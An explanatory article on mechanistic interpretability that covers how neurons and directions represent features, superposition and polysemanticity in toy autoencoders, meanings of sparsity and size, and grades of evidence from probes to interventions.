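# How neural networks of different sizes represent concepts, and how easily those concepts can be found

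## Neurons, features and what counts as finding a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules the trained network uses to distinguish French from Spanish, and no parameter is labelled "French". Still, a network that continues French text in French must represent the language somewhere in the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability is the study of those intermediate numbers and what they represent.

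Researchers often ask whether a network represents a particular concept in one component, in a handful, or in a pattern across thousands. The answer depends on the concept, the size of the network and the search method. Researchers have studied networks ranging from toy models with one or two hidden dimensions to language models as large as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and their results do not fully agree. Part of the disagreement is about the networks themselves, but much of it arises because researchers use the words "feature", "sparse", "size" and "found" to mean different things.

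### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. In small experiments this is usually the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs side by side, and their activations on one input, written in a row, form a vector. A layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a space of 512 dimensions, with one axis per neuron, and 512 is the layer's width. (Papers on vision models often write "unit" for neuron.)

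Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it maintains a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give of this design, a layer takes the stream's current value $h$ and computes

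$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position alone:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream to a hidden layer, which is typically much wider. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back. (Both formulas omit a rescaling step.) The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$ are the model's neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) write in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that MLP layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters and do most of the feature extraction, which is why searches for neurons concentrate there. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which an activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as positive.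 For these models, researchers sometimes describe a neuron's positive and negative activations, called its "poles", separately.

Whether we should expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate of a network's activations depends on whether the coordinate axes are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to test this, using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. If we multiply every embedding by some invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the coordinates change but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to line up with any particular coordinate of the embeddings. The same is true of the residual stream.

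In the hidden layer of an MLP, rotating the activations before the nonlinearity and undoing the rotation afterward can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each axis separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). This dependence on the axes encourages features to align with neurons. When a feature has its own neuron, ReLU can cut off its weak or spurious values without affecting other features, whereas a feature spread across several neurons shares its thresholds with whatever else those neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee alignment, and they report that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare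 in large language models.

### What a feature is

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A concept is a feature that people can recognise. The field has no agreed definition of a feature, so this one is a working definition.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes those they don't yet understand, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might have discovered. The third counts a property if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. This circularity is a real problem when comparing networks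 of different sizes, because the definition guarantees that features get their own neurons in a large enough network, and no experiment could show otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property that most humans would recognise, which is narrower but lets people label examples.

Other authors use "feature" for something inside the network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a representation a feature and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. The word has a third meaning in the theory of deep learning. As *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes, "feature learning" there refers to how a mathematical object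 built from the network's gradients changes during training. This notion is precise but of little help in finding a concept such as French text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clarifies much of this by using philosophers' distinction between the content of a representation, or what it is about, and its vehicle, or what carries it. "French text" is a content, while neurons and directions are vehicles.

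The idea of a feature direction is that a layer's activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input and the vector $w_i$ is its direction. The simplest way to read feature $i$ back is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. A feature with its own neuron is the special case in which $w_i$ runs along one axis. How the network works out $f_i$ from the raw text may be as nonlinear as one likes; only the last step, from strengths to activations, is linear. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if "gender" and "royalty" each had a direction.

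Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. But there are well-documented exceptions, including features that extend over several interacting subspaces. A search for single directions will miss these features or find only part of them.

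### Three ways to code a concept

Gurnee and colleagues describe how neurons can represent concepts using three types of code from neuroscience. In a local code, one neuron represents one concept. The standard example is a cell that responds to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In a sparse code, a small subset of neurons represents a concept. In the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, Gurnee and colleagues traced the phrase "social security" to a combination of neurons, each of which also fires on many unrelated phrases. In a population code, the activity of a whole region represents a concept. For instance, cells in the motor cortex each respond to a broad range of arm movements, so a good estimate of where the arm is going requires pooling many of them.

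A sparse code can represent many more concepts than a local code with the same number of neurons. With a local code, a hundred neurons can represent a hundred concepts. If each concept instead uses a set of three neurons, there are 161,700 possible sets. But concepts can be confused when several are present at once. Suppose one concept uses neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 4, 5 and 6. When both are present, all six neurons fire, so a third concept that uses neurons 1, 4 and 5 also appears to be present. This false signal is an example of interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. The extra sets are therefore useful only if few concepts occur together.

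Gurnee and colleagues treat the sparse code as the analogue of superposition. The analogy is loose, since three neurons may represent one concept and no other, but it fits their "social security" neurons.

### Several meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" can describe at least two properties of a layer, and a layer can have one without the other. Representational sparsity is how few neurons are needed to tell, across many inputs, whether a given feature is present. Gurnee and colleagues measure it with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. Activation sparsity is how small a share of the layer's neurons is active on a single input.

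A layer can have high representational sparsity even when many of its neurons fire at once. If every concept has its own neuron, representational sparsity is as high as it can be, but half the neurons will fire on any given text if half of all concepts are present in it. A layer can also have few active neurons without representing a concept in a small set of them. For example, if only twenty of a layer's ten thousand neurons fire on any input, but French sentences activate a different twenty each time, no small set of neurons indicates French.

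Recent measurements of activation sparsity show how many neurons a language model needs on each token to predict text with little added error, but not how many it needs to recognise a concept such as French. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they were testing to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number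 of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold.

"Sparse" has two other uses that are common enough to cause confusion. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a "sparse feature" is one that is rarely present in the data. This is a property of the world the network models, and it holds before training begins. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply the word to circuits, the sets of components that together produce some behaviour. They found that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries that many researchers had adopted in place of neurons.

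### Superposition and polysemanticity

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition is a property of directions. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap but still allow the features to be read. Writers often use superposition and polysemanticity interchangeably, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-neuron example that separates them.

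Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons whose activations may take either sign could represent one feature along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron's activation becomes $0.71f_1 - 0.71f_2$ and the second's becomes $0.71f_1 + 0.71f_2$. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Each feature can therefore be read without any error from the other, and reversing the rotation would return each feature to its own neuron.

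A layer can store two features in a single dimension. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the layer can store $h = f_1 - f_2$. The two features then have directions +1 and −1, which overlap as much as directions can. Yet ReLU applied to $h$ returns the first feature, and ReLU applied to $-h$ returns the second. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present independently in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in ten thousand, and the ReLU readout accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in each feature. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are. Rare features seldom interfere with each other when the readout uses ReLU, which is roughly why training can produce such arrangements.

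Finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that a network uses superposition. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

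Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on who judges its features to be unrelated. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) revisits classic cases in InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a famous neuron that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped establish the superposition reading of that network but now rejects it, proposing instead that neurons start with one feature and extend to neighbouring ones. One language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also argues that a single car neuron in a small network corresponds to many neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one, so whether the small network's neuron has one meaning or twenty depends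 on whether one counts "car" as a concept.

Part of this dispute is about evidence, and part is about how to count a neuron's meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output on a single occasion. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Like the word "bank", a neuron can have several meanings across many texts but almost always has only one in a given sentence.

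### What "size" can mean

When a paper reports that something changes "with scale", scale usually means the number of parameters. Gurnee and colleagues' seven models, for example, range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Superposition, however, is defined by width, which is related to parameter count only through the shape of the network. The total number of neurons is a third quantity.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion parameters, a residual stream 4,096 dimensions wide, and 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all. Doubling the width of every layer in such a model would double the number of neurons and roughly quadruple the number of parameters, because each weight matrix would grow in both dimensions. Doubling the number of layers would double both neurons and parameters but leave the residual stream the same width, with no more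 room for features at any one point. The extra layers might hold different features or compute existing ones in more steps, but a single layer would be as crowded as before if it represented as many features.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count further because they send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called "experts". The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied has 35 billion parameters, but the experts chosen for a token in a given layer contain a total of 4,096 neurons, fewer than one layer of the much smaller Llama contains.

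Crowding depends on a network's width relative to the number of features, so knowing the width alone is not enough. A toy network with two dimensions has enough room for two features, but a network with thousands of dimensions may be badly crowded if its data contain millions of features worth representing. Experimenters set both numbers in toy networks, but nobody knows the number of features in a trained language model. This is one reason it is so uncertain whether results from toy networks transfer to trained language models.

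### Ways of looking, and grades of finding

Researchers have four main ways of locating a feature. They can collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what these top-activating examples have in common. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations. They can learn a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few dictionary entries. They can also intervene by setting a neuron or direction to zero (ablation), or by strengthening it, and observe how the outputs change. A feature's discoverability is how easily a specified method finds it with the labels, data and computing budget available. Discoverability depends on both the feature and the method, so a feature that a probe finds easily may never appear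 in a list of top-activating examples.

The methods can disagree even about a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe one in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the token "John" on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Those inputs look unrelated to one another, even though the neuron's effect on the output is simple.

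The methods also support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and Joshi and colleagues reach a similar ordering from the theory of causation. Four levels are enough for most purposes. Joshi and colleagues' running example illustrates them. A chat model refuses some requests, and someone claims to have found "refusal" inside it.

The weakest claim is that refusal is readable, meaning that some decoder can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. A successful probe shows that refusal is readable from a layer, but not that the layer represents it, since an earlier layer may encode some other property of the request that affects both the activations and the refusal. A poor score from a linear probe is also only weak evidence that a feature is absent. In the one-dimensional example above, a linear probe would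 explain at most half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

A stronger claim is that the feature lies in particular neurons or along a particular direction. This can be hard to establish because several candidates may fit the data equally well. If praise and restaurants always appear together in the texts under study, no analysis of those texts can separate a "praise" direction from a "restaurant" direction, or from anything in between. Texts in which one varies without the other would help, but a larger sample of the same kind would not.

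Only an intervention can support the next claim, that the network uses the feature. For example, researchers can suppress the direction and see whether the model stops refusing. According to Joshi and colleagues, a positive result shows only that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested. The direction need not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Barez and colleagues similarly note that other structures that matter to refusal may exist alongside a refusal direction that researchers have actually found and used for steering.

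The highest standard is an account of the feature that predicts what the network will do in cases not used to produce the account. Tigges and colleagues partly meet this standard for single neurons. Using a short written description of a neuron, a second model judged with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the alternative was random text, which is easy to rule out. The model also simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating it. Only the 73 percent figure measures an effect on the network's output. Predicting a refusal this way would require descriptions of many neurons and their connections.

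Meeting one of these grades does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe reads a concept with high accuracy, yet steering along the probe's direction does not reliably change behaviour. Comparisons between networks must therefore use the same grade for each network. If a probe succeeds in a small model and an ablation fails in a large one, that is not evidence that the concept became harder to find.

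All four grades need a control, because an analysis can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A trained network's score therefore means little without the same method's score on an untrained network of the same shape.

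## Toy networks with too little and too much room

In a toy network, unlike a trained language model, the experimenter invents the features, sets how often each one appears, and can see from the weights where training placed it. Elhage and colleagues built the best-known toy network in 2022. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer.

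### The squeeze and the readout

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number $x_i$ is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. At $S = 0.95$, a given feature is active on one input in twenty. Features are rarely active in order to imitate natural data, where most image patches contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which determines how much errors on that feature count.

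A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, maps the input to $h = Wx$. Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The readout applies the same matrix in reverse, adds a bias and passes the result through a ReLU:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

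Before the ReLU, the readout for feature $i$ is $\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i$. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, which vanishes only if every other active feature's direction is perpendicular to $W_i$.

Without the ReLU, sharing dimensions gains nothing. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

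$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, and the second grows as directions overlap. For two features in one dimension, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and both importances set to 1, the expression simplifies to $1 + (1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2)^2$. Its lowest value is 1, which the network reaches by storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. Splitting the dimension between them can also reach 1 but can't go lower, and if one feature matters more, storing that one alone is strictly better. Sparsity doesn't appear in the formula, so making the features rarer doesn't make splitting any better.

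The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative errors differently. Suppose feature $j$ is active at strength 1 and all other features are absent. The readout for feature $i$ should be 0, but its input to the ReLU is $W_i \cdot W_j + b_i$. If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart and the bias is zero, this input is negative and the ReLU sets it to 0. If they are slightly less than 90 degrees apart, a small negative bias can also make the input negative, though it weakens the readout when feature $i$ is present. Interference that the ReLU removes in this way adds no error when only one feature is active. When features are rare enough, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the loss.

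### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a layer stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present. Shi and colleagues calculate exactly how much error this failure causes if each feature is present independently with probability $p$.

At $p = 0.05$, both features are present on 0.25 percent of inputs. On those inputs the network outputs 0 for both, an error of size 1 on each feature, so its expected squared error is $2p^2 = 0.005$. Storing one feature exactly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of $p = 0.05$, ten times as much. Outputting the dropped feature's average instead of 0 reduces this only to 0.0475. Each feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, and the ReLU recovers a share $1 - p^2/(p(1-p)) = 1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, or about 95 percent.

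A linear readout of the same stored number, $h$, recovers half of each feature's variance, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $h$ and a linear rule cannot separate them. At $p = 0.05$, the unrecovered variance of the two features totals 0.0475, which equals the error from dropping one feature and guessing its average. The table gives the same quantities for other values of $p$.

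| Probability $p$ | Cost of sharing, $2p^2$ | Cost of dropping one, $p$ | Variance recovered by ReLU | Variance recovered by linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart. The network recovers a feature exactly when it is active alone, because its overlap with each of the others is −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two are equally active, the network recovers each at half its strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

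### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Training can thus give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or leave it out. To map when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They held the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both were active from always to one input in a hundred. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

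The result resembles a phase diagram in physics, with regions separated by sharp boundaries. The 0/1 version of the problem shows roughly where they lie. If the second feature has importance $I$, the loss is $Ip$ when the network drops that feature, $p$ when it drops the first, and $(1+I)p^2$ when the two share the dimension. For two equally important features, sharing gives the lowest loss whenever $p$ is below one half. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is best only when $p$ is below about 9 percent, and above that the network does better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the limit is again about 9 percent, but above it the network does better to drop the first. The boundaries are sharp because two quite different arrangements have the same loss there, so a tiny change in $p$ or $I$ replaces one with the other.

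Larger versions follow the same pattern. With twenty features of steadily falling importance in five dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the five most important features and discarded the rest. As the features became rarer, the network first added less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important kept their own dimensions. With the sparsest data, every feature shared dimensions with others.

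These diagrams show the arrangements that training reached, which aren't always the best ones, and the theoretical versions compare only a few hand-picked candidates. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published alongside the original paper, in which Tom McGrath calculates the loss exactly for two features in one dimension without a bias. McGrath found another region, at low sparsity and with both features important, where both weights are near 0.71. The network then stores the sum of the two features and estimates each as half of that sum. A search for either feature would find the same direction, which responds to both.

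### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

When all features are equally important and equally rare, the shared directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions and found opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (roughly, cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The directions spread out much like electrons repelling one another on the surface of a sphere. They form many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

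Their measure of how much room a feature gets is its dimensionality, which later work calls capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. A feature in an opposite pair has a denominator of $1 + 1$ and a capacity of 1/2. In a triangle, the denominator is $1 + 1/4 + 1/4$, so the capacity is 2/3. A tetrahedron gives 3/4 and a pentagon 2/5. In three dimensions, five features can form a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. Their capacities add up to $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$, the number of dimensions.

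Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that the total capacity of all features can never exceed the number of dimensions. They then worked out how capacity is divided among features in a network with the lowest possible loss. Among features that share dimensions, the last bit of capacity given to each must lower the loss by the same amount, since otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last bit of capacity lowers the loss by more than that amount, and no capacity if its first bit would lower the loss by less.

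A different toy network gives exact numbers. Its neurons square their inputs, and its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. If the kurtosis is at or below 3, the value for a normal distribution, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is 0 on 95 percent of inputs and takes one of two opposite values on the rest has a kurtosis of 20. If all features are like this, those with importance above some threshold $\lambda$ get a full dimension, those below about $0.1\lambda$ get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. A feature with importance $0.5\lambda$ gets 0.44 of a dimension. Widening the layer lowers $\lambda$, so some features that had been dropped start to share dimensions, and some that had been sharing get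 a full one.

This rule looks more general than the polygons. Scherlis and colleagues derived it without relying on the exact definition of capacity, whereas their own network produced one large, less orderly group of directions instead of small shapes. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that the geometry was partly peculiar to their model. Capacity measures only how directions overlap, not how accurately a given decoder reads a feature or whether a larger network would use the feature.

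Because of this budget, a wider layer can be just as crowded as a narrower one. Elhage and colleagues found that in networks with 400 identical features and far fewer dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Each learned feature still had the same share of a dimension, and the added room went to features that the narrower network had dropped.

### Features that occur together

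So far the features have been independent, which makes interference pure noise, but words in real text are correlated. A passage that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December, so a readout for "Christmas" that picks up a little of "December" will be right more often than chance.

Suppose two features have equal variance and a positive correlation $\rho$, and a network with one hidden dimension stores their sum instead of their difference. The best linear readout then recovers a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of each feature's variance. This share is 50 percent with no correlation and 95 percent at $\rho = 0.9$, even without a ReLU. The rule that a linear readout gains nothing from sharing therefore holds only for features that are close to independent.

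In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this on text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding words such as "the" and "of", and represented each passage as a list of ones and zeros showing which of them it contained. They then trained the same ReLU autoencoder to compress these lists. The features were still known exactly, but they were now correlated as words are in real text.

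The learned direction for "December" helped the readout for "Christmas", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout recovered 98 percent of their variance. When given the band name "Beatles" alone, the network failed almost completely to reproduce it. In real passages it recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles". A researcher who tested only isolated words would therefore wrongly conclude that the network had hardly stored the name. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

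How much a network relies on such help depends on its width and training. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clear clusters. With 800 the clusters weakened, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favours clusters because they require a smaller sum of squared weights. That sum is 10,000 if each of 10,000 words has a direction of length 1, but 200 if the network captures only the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence. The width at which words separate also varies. As the layer widened, the months moved towards perpendicular directions while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly sequence.

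Elhage and colleagues had already experimented with correlated features, and found that training placed them at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was not, and merged them into a single direction if space was tighter still. Prieto and colleagues add evidence that in text the overlap can itself be useful. They don't fully explain when a network will exploit correlation and when it will filter it out, and an autoencoder for word lists is much simpler than a language model. Still, their result complicates any search for a clean direction for each concept, since the direction for "Christmas" may contain some "December" because the mixture works better.

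### From directions to neurons

The hidden layer in these networks has no neurons in the strict sense, because rotating it changes nothing. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, on the hidden layer. They used ten features and five neurons. When features were present on at least half of all inputs, each neuron represented one feature, which left no neurons for the other five. When features were present on at most 4 percent of inputs, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. All ten features fitted because five neurons make exactly ten pairs.

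That network doesn't need a hidden ReLU to copy its input, so the next version had to compute the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Forty neurons can handle twenty features this way, but the experiment used a hundred. On dense data, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present on 10 percent of inputs, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1 percent all forty were highly polysemantic.

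In one network between these extremes, the neurons for the most important features were mostly monosemantic, while a few others each carried many unimportant features. Many neurons had one large weight, for a main feature, and several small ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, and the other features show up only in its weaker activations, so anyone who judged it by its top-activating examples would call it monosemantic.

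### More neurons than features

All of these networks had too few neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons until there were more than enough. They generated 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so a typical input contained eight active features. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions. The network received only these 64 numbers and had to recover all 512 features through a single layer of neurons. This is a little like an MLP layer reading from a narrower residual stream. The features share 64 dimensions however many neurons there are, and the experiment tests whether the neurons can separate them.

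A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total activation when each feature was presented alone at full strength. As networks gained neurons, the loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features, then levelled off. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with network size, and in the largest networks it was still rising late in training, after the loss had stopped improving.

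Some of the additional neurons represented features that already had a neuron, but they did not simply duplicate the first one. A weak reading of a feature is probably interference from other features, so the best response is close to zero, while a strong reading is probably genuine. A single ReLU neuron's response bends only once, where the neuron starts to fire, but two neurons together can produce a response with two bends. They can output almost nothing for weak readings, rise steeply through uncertain ones and follow strong ones closely. A larger network may therefore use several neurons for one feature to represent its strength more precisely.

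Having more neurons did not always make a network monosemantic, however. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, and varied only the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. The trained networks had the same loss but represented the features very differently. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons fired for most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks did the task.

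The two kinds of neuron differed in their biases, which were moderately negative in the monosemantic ones and positive in the polysemantic ones. This makes sense because a neuron with a negative bias fires only when its input is strong, and interference is usually weak. Jermyn and colleagues then tried starting training with biases near −1 instead of near 0. At first no neuron fired, so the network could not learn. They therefore let the biases drift slowly back towards zero until the neurons began to fire, and switched the drift off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate. Their loss was slightly lower than that of networks with the ordinary starting point when there were more neurons than features, but slightly higher with 256 to 512 neurons, which fits the idea that mixing features is useful when neurons are scarce.

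Even the cleanest of these networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the 64 dimensions of the input. When the researchers changed the input to 32 dimensions, the number fell to 33, and with 128 dimensions it rose to 130. Together these neurons add a small amount to each feature's output in proportion to that feature's apparent strength. They respond to many features because this correction applies to all features alike, so giving the network more neurons would not replace them with neurons that each respond to one feature.

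The treatment also stopped working when too many features were active at once. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained once a typical input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions. On a version of the absolute-value task, the negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or a slower drift. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses on that task, so training that produced a mixed network had reached a worse solution.

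### Neurons mixed by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe another way that neurons can come to represent more than one concept, even when there are plenty of neurons. They call it incidental polysemanticity, and it arises from the random weights a network starts with. By chance, one neuron will respond slightly more to dogs than any other neuron does, and training increases that difference. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

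Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, studies this in an autoencoder much like that of Elhage and colleagues, with tied weights, a ReLU at the output, no biases, and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with equal force, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight away from zero in proportion to its current size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron. If two features come to depend on the same neuron and their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates the features, so the neuron stays polysemantic.

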